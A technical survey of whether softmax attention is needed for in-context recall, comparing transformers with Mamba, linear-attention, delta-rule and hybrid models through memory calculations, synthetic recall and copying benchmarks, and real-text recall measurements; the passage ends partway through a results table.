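# Is Attention Needed for In-Context Recall? Evidence from State-Space, Recurrent and Hybrid Language Models

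## Two ways a model keeps earlier text, and what "needed" can mean

In-context recall is a language model's ability to retrieve a specific item from earlier in its input when given a cue. Transformers, the design behind most of today's large language models, do this with attention, an operation that compares the current word with a stored record of every earlier one. As the text grows, so do the record and the computation needed to produce each new word. State-space models such as Mamba, linear attention and other recurrent designs keep a memory of constant size, so the computation per word doesn't grow, but they usually recall worse. Whether a model needs attention for recall depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "need" means.

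Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them for Meta's Llama-2 model). The context is the sequence of tokens that forms the model's input at a given moment. Developers train the model on next-token prediction, which means using the context to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the model picks a token, appends it to the context and predicts again.

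*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) gives an everyday example of recall. A text mentions that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen before going to work. Later the model has to answer where the notebook is or continue the words "her notebook in the". The cue is the notebook and the item is "kitchen". General knowledge doesn't help, because the information about Maya appears only in the text.

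Many test questions lack that last property, and a model can answer them from facts it learned in training and stored in its weights. Asked who played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth*, a model may produce "David Bowie" without using the document. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured this by replacing every mention of the answer in the document with a random substitute, such as "Syrup Check" for David Bowie. On questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, a small transformer gave the substitute 16.4% of the time and the true answer 13.4% of the time. When the prompt instead repeated the four words just before the answer in the document, the model gave the substitute 73.8% of the time and the true answer 3.8% of the time. A correct answer to a trivia question is therefore rather weak evidence of recall, which is one reason researchers like tests built from random pairs, such as multi-query associative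 recall (MQAR).

Remembering the gist is also different from recalling a detail. A model might remember that the story is about a forgetful person on a weekday morning and still be unable to name the room. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a blog post from a research group that develops state-space models, compares transformers to databases and state-space models to brains. A person cannot recite a phone book after reading it once, but can keep a rough summary of years of conversation. The post acknowledges that the analogy is superficial, but the analogy does explain why a model can be good at predicting text in general and poor at exact lookup.

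Tracking a changing state is a different skill from recall. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two snippets of computer code. In the first, five variables start with the values 0 to 4, successive lines swap those values, and the model must apply the swaps in order to find the final value of one variable. In the second, the code defines a long list of zeros and ones, and the model must give the entry at position 36, which is plain recall. Transformers of fixed depth cannot do the first task at every length, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, while some recurrent models can. A model with poor recall is therefore not necessarily weaker at other tasks.

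### Attention and its cache

An attention layer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. It multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, where $t$ is the token's position. The key works as an address and the value as the content filed there. The query is what the current token looks up. In the scaled form that Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, start from, the output at position $t$ is

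$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}\, v_i$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The layer takes the dot product of the query with every key so far, which gives one score per earlier token. It then applies the exponential function and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive weights that sum to one. This step is the softmax. Finally it averages the values with those weights. Practical models run several such operations, called heads, side by side in each layer.

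The exponential is important for recall because it turns a modest difference in score into a very large difference in weight. If the right key scores 8 points more than another, it gets about 3,000 times the weight, and the average is then very close to the right key's value.

A later query might match any earlier key, so the layer must store all the keys and their values, which make up the KV cache. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) points out that the memory and computation for each new token grow linearly with the length of the input.

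### Linear attention as a running sum

Suppose the softmax is simply left out, so that the raw dot products serve as weights. The order of multiplication is then free to change:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i v_i^\top\Big)^{\top} q_t$$

The sum in brackets contains no query. It is a matrix, built by adding up one product of key and value per token, and the layer can update it as it goes along and throw the individual keys and values away:

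$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

This is linear attention. The matrix $S_t$ is the recurrent state, and it has the same number of entries after ten tokens as after ten million. That number is the state size, written $S$ without a subscript. (State-space papers often use "state size" to mean only the number of entries per input channel.) A fixed-state model is one whose entire memory of earlier text has constant size.

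The version that Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced also applies a fixed function $\phi$ that makes all entries of the keys and queries positive, and keeps a second running sum, of the keys alone, to normalise the weights. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) therefore counts $d^2 + d$ numbers of memory for a head of dimension $d$, each stored to a finite number of bits. Most later models drop the normaliser. Reproducing softmax attention exactly with the running sum would require a $\phi$ with infinitely many outputs, and therefore a state with infinitely many entries.

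Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention, apart from normalisation, uses the same arithmetic as systems from the early 1990s in which one network rewrites another's weights while reading the input.

Because the two sides of the equation are equal, a model that kept every key and value but had no softmax would produce exactly the same output as the fixed-size matrix. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, conclude that an endlessly growing store has no advantage over a fixed one unless the lookup can distinguish sharply between the stored items. Attention therefore contributes both a complete record and a selective way of reading it.

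### Three items in two numbers

A small calculation shows what goes wrong in the running sum. Let the text place three objects in numbered rooms: the notebook in room 3, the umbrella in room 5 and the wallet in room 10. Each value is one number and each key has two entries, so the whole state is two numbers. Take the keys

- notebook: (1, 0)
- umbrella: (0, 1)
- wallet: (0.6, 0.8)

After the first two objects, the state is 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 5). Reading it with the notebook's key gives 3, and reading it with the umbrella's key gives 5. Both are right because the two keys are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), so neither item affects the other's reading. The wallet then adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). The state becomes (9, 13), and every reading is now wrong. The readings put the notebook in room 9, the umbrella in room 13 and the wallet in room 15.8.

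This is interference, an error that arises because several items overlap in one shared memory. No choice of the two numbers can place all three items correctly, because the wallet's reading always equals 0.6 times the notebook's plus 0.8 times the umbrella's. A state that places the notebook and umbrella correctly must therefore put the wallet in room 5.8.

Softmax attention over a cache of the same three pairs can recover the values almost exactly. When the queries are twenty times as long as the matching keys and the factor $\sqrt{d}$ is left out, it returns 3.00, 5.09 and 9.91. When they are fifty times as long, each error is below a thousandth. Longer queries don't help the running sum, because they scale the right and wrong contributions equally. Without the softmax, the cache gives 3 + 0 + 6 = 9 for the notebook, the same wrong answer as the compressed state.

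Schlag and colleagues note that keys with $d$ entries allow at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so a layer that stores more than $d$ associations will make retrieval errors. The limit is softer in practice, because a language model can tolerate some error in the reading as long as the right token gets the highest score, and because a space of modest dimension has room for a very large number of almost orthogonal directions. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of recall in Mamba on this fact. With almost orthogonal keys, interference grows gradually as the layer stores more items.

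### Forgetting, overwriting, and where Mamba fits

Much of the work on fixed-state models since 2020 concerns what to do with the old state before writing to it. A forget gate shrinks it:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the gate's value, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. The gate makes room for new material by weakening older material. If $\alpha_t$ stays at 0.99, an item written a thousand tokens ago has shrunk to about 0.00004 of its original strength, so a model that has to recall over long distances must learn to keep $\alpha_t$ even closer to 1.

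The delta rule removes only what lies under the current key:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \big(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top$$

where $\beta_t$ is a write strength, also computed from the token. The layer in effect reads the value that the state now returns for $k_t$, subtracts it, and writes the new value in its place. Irie and Gershman offer a simple case where this helps. If a text gives the same pair twice, the running sum stores the value at double strength, while the delta rule finds nothing to correct and leaves the state alone.

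In the example of the three rooms, the delta rule with $\beta = 1$ retrieves 5.8 with the wallet's key, adds the missing 4.2, and ends with the state (5.52, 8.36). The wallet, the newest item, is now recalled as exactly 10. The older items, the notebook and the umbrella, are recalled as 5.52 and 8.36, which is closer than before but still wrong. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such variants do better at associative recall than purely additive ones, and gives an efficient way to train them.

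Mamba comes from a separate line of research with its own notation. A state-space model updates a hidden state by $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and reads it out by $y_t = C_t^\top h_t$. In Mamba, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so the layer can store some tokens in the state and skip others. In terms of linear attention, $B_t$ corresponds to the key, $x_t$ to the value and $C_t$ to the query. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) made this correspondence exact with Mamba-2, whose $A_t$ is a single number per head and whose update is the forget-gate formula above.

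The original Mamba is a looser fit, since it decays different parts of the state at different rates and surrounds the update with other components. Koren and colleagues stripped most of those away and arrived at linear attention with a short convolution in front, a small filter that mixes each token with the few just before it. The best-known members of the family differ mainly in what they do to the old state:

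| Model | What happens to $S_{t-1}$ before the new write |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | Nothing |
| Mamba-2 | Shrinks by one factor per head |
| Gated Linear Attention | Shrinks by a separate factor for each key channel |
| DeltaNet | Loses what it held under the current key |
| Gated DeltaNet | Shrinks by one factor per head and loses what it held under the current key |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Shrinks channel by channel and loses what it held under the current key |

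RWKV, another recurrent family, has moved in the same direction. Its fifth version uses a fixed decay per channel, and its seventh combines decay with selective erasure. None of these rules makes the state larger.

A hybrid model combines attention layers or heads, which can look up earlier text exactly, with fixed-state ones, which keep a fixed-size summary of it. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, repeats three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Its developers expected the attention layers to handle recall and the recurrent layers to track state, and they report better benchmark scores overall than for a closely matched transformer. How the two kinds of layer actually divide the work is an empirical question.

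### How much memory each kind of layer uses

Merrill and colleagues list what one layer must store for a text of about 32,000 tokens, using 16 bits for each number. A mebibyte (MiB) is a little over a million bytes.

| Layer | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head attention | 268.4 million | 512 MiB |
| Attention with heads sharing keys and values in groups | 67.1 million | 128 MiB |
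| The same, restricted to the latest 4,096 tokens | 8.39 million | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.55 million | 1.05 MiB |

The full cache is 485 times the size of the recurrent state, and at twice the length it would be 970 times the size, because only the cache grows with length. Full multi-head attention adds 8,192 numbers per token, so its cache is smaller than the Gated DeltaNet state until the 68th token, which is about a paragraph into the text.

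The sliding-window layer in the third row uses softmax attention, but its memory stops growing at 4,096 tokens, and the layer cannot directly access text from before that window. Having attention somewhere in a model therefore does not guarantee access to the whole text.

A hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full attention layer holds about 515 MiB, three quarters less than the 2,048 MiB for four full attention layers. The single attention layer accounts for more than 99% of that 515 MiB. To save much more, a designer has to reduce the attention itself, which makes it important to know what the model would lose.

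### Four senses of "needed"

In the strictest sense, attention is needed only if provably no model without it can recall. It is not needed in this sense for MQAR, the standard synthetic task, because Koren and colleagues construct a single simplified Mamba layer, without attention, that solves it with probability 1. The construction avoids interference by giving every token in the vocabulary its own orthogonal direction. But for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the state would have about two billion entries, some 3,700 times as many as the Gated DeltaNet layer in the table. A state of constant size will provably fail at some point if the text keeps introducing new items to remember, so unlimited recall needs a memory that grows. This proof does not settle whether that memory has to take the form of softmax attention.

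Most practical disputes are about whether attention is needed at a given memory budget. The answer depends on how many items the text contains, how large the state is and how often the model may err. Koren and colleagues find that for reliable recall the state must grow in proportion to the number of facts, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. One can therefore estimate whether a 1 MiB state is enough for a given task. Full multi-head attention could keep only 67 tokens in 1.05 MiB and would have to discard the rest, so a tight budget does not automatically favour attention.

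Attention might also be needed for learning. Without it, a model may have enough memory for recall but never learn to use it through ordinary next-token training. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a DeltaNet language model a 4,096-token passage twice in a row and measured how well it predicted the second copy when given the correct preceding tokens at each step. After ordinary training, it predicted about 50% of the tokens correctly, roughly the same as when it had never seen the passage. After further training on copying, it reached 99.8% with the same architecture and state size. The state was already large enough, so a low recall score after ordinary training does not by itself show that a model has too little memory.

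The last sense of "needed" concerns one particular trained model. Researchers test for it by ablation, which means disabling part of the model and seeing what it can no longer do. If recall collapses when they disable a hybrid's attention layers, that hybrid, as trained, needs those layers for recall.

Attention can be needed in one of these senses but not another, so evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The Mamba construction shows that recall without attention is possible in principle, but a recurrent model may still fail to learn it from web text. Ablation results are perhaps the easiest to over-interpret. Even if a hybrid's recall depends entirely on attention, its recurrent layers may have ample room for the same items and go unused only because recall through attention was easier to learn. Those layers might have learned recall if the developers had trained the network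 without attention from the start or rewarded recall more strongly. Conversely, if recall survived the ablation on short texts, that would not show that the recurrent state could cope with long ones.

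## Synthetic tests: associative recall and copying

To measure recall by itself, researchers mostly train a small model from scratch on sequences of random tokens. The score shows how well an architecture can learn recall when it is trained on nothing else. Much of this work uses two tests. In associative recall, the model reads pairs of tokens and, when one token appears again, must give its partner. In copying, it must reproduce an entire string.

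### One query at the end

Both tests appear in *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), which describes a network with a separate memory of 128 slots that it can search by content. For associative recall, the network read a list of two to six items, each of 18 random bits, then received one of them again and had to output the next item in the list. After about 30,000 training sequences it made almost no errors, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, still made some after a million. Both networks had fixed-size memories, so the difference in results depended partly on how each network looks things up.

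In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) gave single-query associative recall the form that later work adopted. A network sees several key–value pairs and then one key, and must return that key's value. In the string "c9k8j3f1??c", for example, the keys are letters and the values are digits, so the answer is 9. At each step, their model decays a matrix slightly and then adds a new outer product to it, much like the forget-gate update of linear attention. With 20 recurrent units each, their model had an error rate of 1.81% and an LSTM had 60.81%. With 100 units, neither made any errors.

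The small LSTM had probably learned almost no letter-digit pairings, even though its error rate was below the 90% expected from guessing digits at random. The published examples contain four pairs each, so a network that stores only which digits appeared, and not their letters, can answer with the most frequent one. For four random digits, that strategy is wrong about 62% of the time, which makes 62% a better baseline for these scores than 90%.

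### Why gated convolutions passed

In 2022 and 2023 many researchers hoped that gated convolutions could replace attention. A convolution computes each output as a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs:

$$y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} k_j \odot u_{i-j}$$

Here $u_{i-j}$ is the input $j$ positions back, $k_j$ is a learned vector of weights, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights depend on the distance $j$, not on the tokens. Gating then multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a transformed copy of the input, which is the only way the layer can adapt its processing to content.

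*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) introduced H3, a state-space model designed with associative recall in mind. The recall test used one query, sequences of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of only 10, and guessing would score 25%. Two-layer H3 scored 99.8% and attention 100%, while two older state-space models scored 86% and 78%. On web text, H3 had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.0, slightly worse than a transformer's 20.6.

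Their account of how H3 solves the task also suggests why the test was easy. Suppose the key is *a* and its value is 3. One part of the layer shifts its input by one position, so the preceding *a* is still available when the 3 arrives. A multiplication puts the 3 into long-term storage only if the preceding token was *a*. At the end, a second multiplication releases the stored value only if the current token is *a*. This mechanism handles one key. A layer can have a separate copy for each of a handful of possible keys, but with thousands it has to share channels between keys, and the items start to interfere.

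Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that gated convolutions passed the synthetic test but still predicted real text worse than attention, mainly at tokens that complete a rare word pair from earlier in the context. They pointed out that earlier tests had used a single query at a fixed position and vocabularies of at most 40 tokens, smaller than the models' width (the number of entries in each token's vector). Language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, and a single passage can require many recalls over different distances. A convolution applies the same filter to every text, so that filter must cover all the distances at once.

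### Many queries: MQAR

Their replacement was multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. The input is a sequence $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ of tokens, and the rule is:

$$\text{for every } i \ge 1:\ \text{if } x_j = x_i \text{ for some } j < i,\ \text{output } x_{j+1}$$

When a token repeats, the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 B A, it must output 3 after the second B and 4 after the second A.

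| Position | Token | Earlier copy | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | none | none |
| 1 | 4 | none | none |
| 2 | B | none | none |
| 3 | 3 | none | none |
| 4 | C | none | none |
| 5 | 6 | none | none |
| 6 | B | position 2 | 3 |
| 7 | A | position 0 | 4 |

In the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 B A, with positions counted from 0, the model has to link each letter to the number that follows it. After position 5 it has to hold all three pairs, because nothing yet indicates which letters will reappear. The B at position 6 matches the B four places back, so the answer is the token after that earlier B, which is 3. The A at position 7 matches the A seven places back, so the answer is 4. C never reappears, so its stored value goes unused. If the sequence stopped at position 6, this would be single-query recall.

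Simran Arora and colleagues reserve half the vocabulary for keys and half for values, and pair them at random for each new sequence. The pairs fill the start of the sequence, and each key appears again later. Short gaps between the two appearances are more common than long ones, as in real text.

With the usual vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a random guess among the 4,096 values is right 0.02% of the time. A model that has kept the set of values but lost the pairings scores about 25% with four pairs, 3% with 32 and 1.6% with 64. A model that stores half the pairs and guesses the rest scores slightly over 50%, so on long lists accuracy is roughly the share of pairs the model has retained.

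### Width against sequence length

For their main experiment, Simran Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on 100,000 such sequences, with lengths from 64 to 512 tokens and widths from 64 to 512. They tried four learning rates for each model and reported the best result. Attention solved the task at every length with a width of 64. The gated convolutions (H3, Hyena, an early RWKV and a stripped-down design called BaseConv) exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. Because the weight matrices in a layer grow with the square of its width, these models need many more parameters to handle longer sequences.

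The researchers then changed BaseConv so that its filter depended on the input. In one version, a hand-written program found matching tokens and placed a spike in the filter at the distance between each pair. This version needed almost the same model width at every sequence length. The original BaseConv therefore lacked a way to choose the distance based on content, which attention does by comparing queries with keys.

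Recurrent models had a different limit, which appeared in a second experiment that kept the length at 256 tokens and raised the number of pairs from 8 to 64. RetNet, a relative of linear attention with a fixed rate of decay, needed more width as the number of pairs increased, presumably because its state had to hold more. Sliding-window attention with a 32-token window matched full attention up to 16 pairs, which fill exactly 32 tokens, and then fell behind. With an 8-token window, it failed at every number of pairs tested.

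These results are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use the test. *Zoology* came out in the same month as Mamba, and its experiments include neither Mamba nor any model with the delta rule.

### Copying

In the copying task, the model reads a string of random tokens followed by a special marker and must then reproduce the string. Graves and colleagues trained their models on sequences of up to 20 random 8-bit vectors. Their network with the searchable memory copied much longer sequences with few mistakes, while the LSTM deteriorated quickly beyond the training lengths.

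Jelassi and colleagues applied the task to language-model architectures, using strings of random letters. They mostly report string-level accuracy, which counts an attempt as correct only if every letter is right. Random guessing would reproduce a ten-letter string about once in 140 trillion attempts. Even a model with 99% accuracy on each letter would reproduce a 300-letter string only 5% of the time, so a sudden drop to zero in string-level accuracy can hide a fairly gradual decline in per-letter accuracy.

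Copying amounts to a chain of recalls in which the model's own output is the cue. After writing a few letters, the model can find the same letters in the original and write the one that comes next. One letter is a poor cue, because each letter occurs about a dozen times in a string of 300. Five are nearly always enough, since the chance that any five-letter run occurs twice in such a string is about 0.4%. To test whether a transformer works this way, Jelassi and colleagues put duplicate runs in the test strings. Runs of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy began to fall at five, which fits a search for the last five letters or so.

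They mainly compared a transformer with a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters. They also included an LSTM with about 40 million, the largest they could get to train. With strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformer. The LSTM did not learn the task at all, even by the more lenient measure of how many individual letters it got right. With strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed 10 times as many examples as the transformer, and the LSTM needed 100 times as many.

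Lack of memory is a poor explanation for this gap. Three hundred random letters contain about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 90 numbers of 16 bits. The best Mamba configuration had a state of 32 numbers for each of at least 1,024 channels in each of its 24 layers. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a fixed-state model must fail once the string contains more information than the state can hold, but these strings were far below that limit. The experiment shows that the two architectures differ greatly in how quickly they learn to copy, though Mamba did learn eventually.

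A further experiment tested whether the models had learned a general procedure. All of them trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied those perfectly, and then faced strings of up to 1,000. Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The transformers declined more slowly, but how slowly depended on how they encoded position:

- RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, did clearly worst of the transformers on longer strings.
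- ALiBi, which penalises distant tokens, did much better. So did a transformer with no position encoding at all.
- Hard-ALiBi, the researchers' own scheme, was almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. It limits some heads to the last few tokens and lets the others search the whole text without regard to position.

Hard-ALiBi suits the five-letter strategy well because its short-range heads can assemble the cue and its other heads can look it up. Attention alone evidently did not guarantee a procedure that works on longer strings.

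More recent fixed-state models can learn to copy far longer texts, as the DeltaNet with the 4,096-token passage shows, although that model received the correct preceding token at every step. In Jelassi and colleagues' version of the test, the model continues from its own output, so one wrong letter can mislead it about the next. Lindqvist and Orvieto froze the recurrent state of their small copying models once copying began, so that the output could not overwrite the original. Their scores therefore come closer to measuring storage alone.

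### Newer models on the same task

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) covers both generations of attention-free models. It returns to single-query recall but makes the task harder, with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192. The researchers trained two-layer models at five widths and several learning rates. They mainly measured the average probability that a model assigns to the right answer. A model that remembered only which values had appeared, not which keys they belonged to, would score about 3%.

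| Architecture | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Based | 92.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Mamba | 74.4 | 79.4 | 88.7 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 66.7 | 85.3 | 55.5 | 84.8 |
| Hyena | 0.1 | 2.6 | 12.7 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| H3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Attention and Based solve the task, Mamba and DeltaNet come close, and the gated convolutions fail. Based is the most relevant to whether recall needs attention, because it almost matches the transformer using short convolutions and linear attention, without softmax attention. Attention also fails when the model is too small, scoring 1.9 at width 16, where Based scored 21.8.

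H3's result casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. The model scored 99.8% with a vocabulary of 10 but about 1% here, although both tests have one query. A large vocabulary and a longer list of pairs seem to be enough to make it fail, even without the multiple queries used in MQAR.

The ranking compares models with equal width but different amounts of memory, and it also depends on other choices, such as the number of layers. With one layer instead of two, Mamba's accuracy rose from 91% to 96%, while attention failed because it solves this task in two steps that take a layer each. DeltaNet's scores also look odd, falling from 85.3 to 55.5 when the width doubles from 64 to 128 and then recovering. A wider model has more memory, so the dip must come from training.

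Other recent experiments support that reading. Lindqvist and Orvieto ran MQAR on six linear-attention variants with a state of 1,024 numbers, and trained them for 128 passes through the data, compared with the 16 used by Aryaman Arora and colleagues. Softmax attention solved every setting, including the one with 64 pairs. The fixed-state models all approached about 32 retrieved pairs. DeltaNet and plain linear attention did best, and the variants with forget gates took longer to reach that level. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew, as expected from interference.

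*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a similar dependence on memory. In gated linear attention, a larger state gave higher accuracy, and more pairs needed a larger state, while softmax attention stayed at 99.9% or above. Plain linear attention did badly with 16 and 24 pairs, even at the best state size tried, although it was among the best in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments. The same update rule can evidently succeed or fail depending on the rest of the model and the training.

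### What the tests leave out

MQAR isolates the storage and lookup of arbitrary pairs, and copying adds the need to keep everything in order. Both tests omit much of what recall involves in real text, including inexact matches. Their queries are identical to the keys, but a reader often has to connect things that are merely related. Simran Arora and colleagues describe this kind of recall but did not measure it. In their example, a writer finds an iPhone too expensive and buys an Android phone instead. A model that later reads "It was much" should predict "cheaper", although no earlier phrase matches.

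The standard tests also place each value right next to its key. Associative Treecall, a task designed by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, instead generates sequences from a random grammar and tests whether a model can identify a token's grammatical parent, which may be several tokens away. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture, including attention, at every width. But the vocabulary had only 20 tokens and some pairings were more common than others, so a model could score well above zero from the statistics alone. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible question–answer pairs out of training, all models did much worse on those pairs. Attention at width 256 dropped from 96% on familiar pairs to 68% on new ones. Mamba's strong result may be partly due to memorised pairings.

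In ordinary language, the right value for a key can also change with the context. For example, people pay in dollars in the United States and in pounds in Britain. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, test this with a task called joint recall. A sequence might begin *A a 3 b 2 B b 4 a 1*, where the capital letters are contexts and the lowercase letters are keys. The correct value for *a* is 3 under *A* and 1 under *B*. A model that stores only one value per lowercase letter fails even if it has enough memory, because it needs to look up each value by both letters.

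Synthetic recall tests also leave out reading comprehension. In the experiment with altered trivia answers, Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested Kimi Delta Attention. It trailed softmax attention by only 2 percentage points when the prompt was the original question, but by 13.5 points when the prompt was the four words before the answer. Synthetic recall is much closer to the four-word prompt. With the original question, a model can fail because it has not understood what the question refers to, and better memory would then help little. A gap on MQAR may therefore hardly show in a benchmark where most errors come from misunderstanding the question.

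Finally, these tests don't let the model store its input selectively, because any pair in MQAR may be queried and copying requires every token. Jelassi and colleagues showed how much this matters with two versions of a lookup task. In both, the model had to find a short query sequence in a random string and output what followed it, after training on strings of up to 30 tokens. In the first version, the query came after the string, so the model had to retain the whole string. Transformers lost little accuracy on strings of up to 100 tokens, while Mamba and the LSTM did poorly beyond the training length. In the second version, the query came first, so the model could ignore everything that didn't match. Mamba and the LSTM then handled longer strings perfectly and outperformed two of the transformers. A fixed-state model's accuracy on the same text can thus depend on whether the query comes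 before or after it.

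## The recall gap in real text and large models

Web pages rarely contain lists of random pairs, so a weakness on MQAR might matter little for ordinary text. Checking this requires finding recall in text that wasn't written as a test. In *Zoology*, Simran Arora and colleagues do this by identifying AR hits, which are tokens that complete a rare word pair already seen in the same context. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later repeats "Tim", the "Rice" that follows is an AR hit. They include only pairs that occur at most 1,250 times in the training data, because a model can complete common pairs such as "of the" from its weights.

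The rule misses recall from a paraphrase and includes some tokens that a model could guess without looking back. But a program can apply it to millions of tokens, so researchers can compare how much worse a model does on AR hits with how much worse it does on other tokens.

### Two measurements, three years apart

Studies of this kind report loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

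Simran Arora and colleagues trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a public mixture of web text, books, code and scientific papers. They compared attention with the gated convolutions of the time. These are the results for some of the models with about 360 million parameters:

| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | AR hits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
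| RWKV (early version) | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV was slightly better than attention on ordinary tokens and much worse on AR hits. Recall's share of the overall gap is the difference in loss on AR hits, multiplied by the share of tokens that are AR hits and divided by the overall difference in loss. On average, AR hits made up 6.4% of the tokens and accounted for 82% of the gap. Even with 1.4 billion parameters, a Hyena model did worse on AR hits than an attention model with 70 million, with a perplexity of 3.43 compared with 2.41.

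In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto published the same kind of analysis for four newer architectures: Gated Linear Attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. They placed each one, and softmax attention, in the same type of layer and trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Of 16 million tokens of new text from that collection, only 1.7% were AR hits.

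Much of the drop from 6.4% to 1.7% comes from the choice of text and tokenizer. With the tokenizer used in *Zoology*, Lindqvist and Orvieto counted 2.4% on FineWeb-Edu and 4.3% on the part of the Pile that is still available, which excludes copyrighted material, so how often a model needs recall depends a good deal on the text.

On AR hits, the four fixed-state models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention. On all other tokens, their loss ranged from 0.02 nats lower to 0.04 nats higher. A gap of 0.22 nats means a fixed-state model gives the right token about 20% less probability than attention does, on average. In the 2023 experiments, Hyena and RWKV trailed attention on AR hits by about 0.65 nats at a similar model size. The two studies used different text, so the comparison is rough, but newer update rules seem to have closed a large part of the gap.

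The remaining gap depends mostly on distance. DeltaNet trailed by 0.12 nats and Kimi Delta Attention by 0.07 when the earlier occurrence was fewer than 512 tokens back, but by 0.46 and 0.33 when it was further back. Only about a sixth of AR hits were that far back.

The gap also depends on whether the cue, the token just before the one to be recalled, is repeated. Lindqvist and Orvieto compared second mentions of rare tokens that followed the same token as before with those that followed a new one. If an article introduces "Doctor Okafor", a later "Doctor Okafor" repeats the cue, while "her colleague Okafor" doesn't. For second mentions at least 512 tokens after the first, the fixed-state models trailed softmax attention by 0.02 to 0.20 nats with a new cue and by 0.52 to 0.85 nats with a repeated one. At a gap of 0.85 nats, a model gives the right token less than half the probability that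 attention does. The figure for repeated cues rests on only about 3,200 tokens, but all four models show the same pattern.

This fits the difference between retaining gist and retaining detail. A model that retains only that Okafor appears somewhere in the article can raise the probability of that name throughout the text. Attention has a large advantage when the text contains a cue that identifies exactly where the name appeared earlier, and a fixed-state model makes less use of that cue when the first mention is far away.

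### Asking a question and repeating the words

In the experiment with altered trivia answers, Kimi Delta Attention likewise fell much further behind softmax attention when given the words before the answer than when given the question. The gap also widened with the original TriviaQA documents, from 1.3 percentage points with the question to 13.8 with the four words before the answer, so altering the answers didn't cause the difference.

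Lindqvist and Orvieto also ran the comparison on two question-answering sets, DROP and Natural Questions, and two document-extraction sets, SWDE and FDA. In SWDE the model has to copy a named field from a web page, and in FDA from a regulatory document about a medical device. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with unaltered documents.

| Task | Original prompt: softmax | Original prompt: Kimi Delta | Preceding words: softmax | Preceding words: Kimi Delta |
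|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 44.0 | 42.7 | 83.6 | 69.8 |
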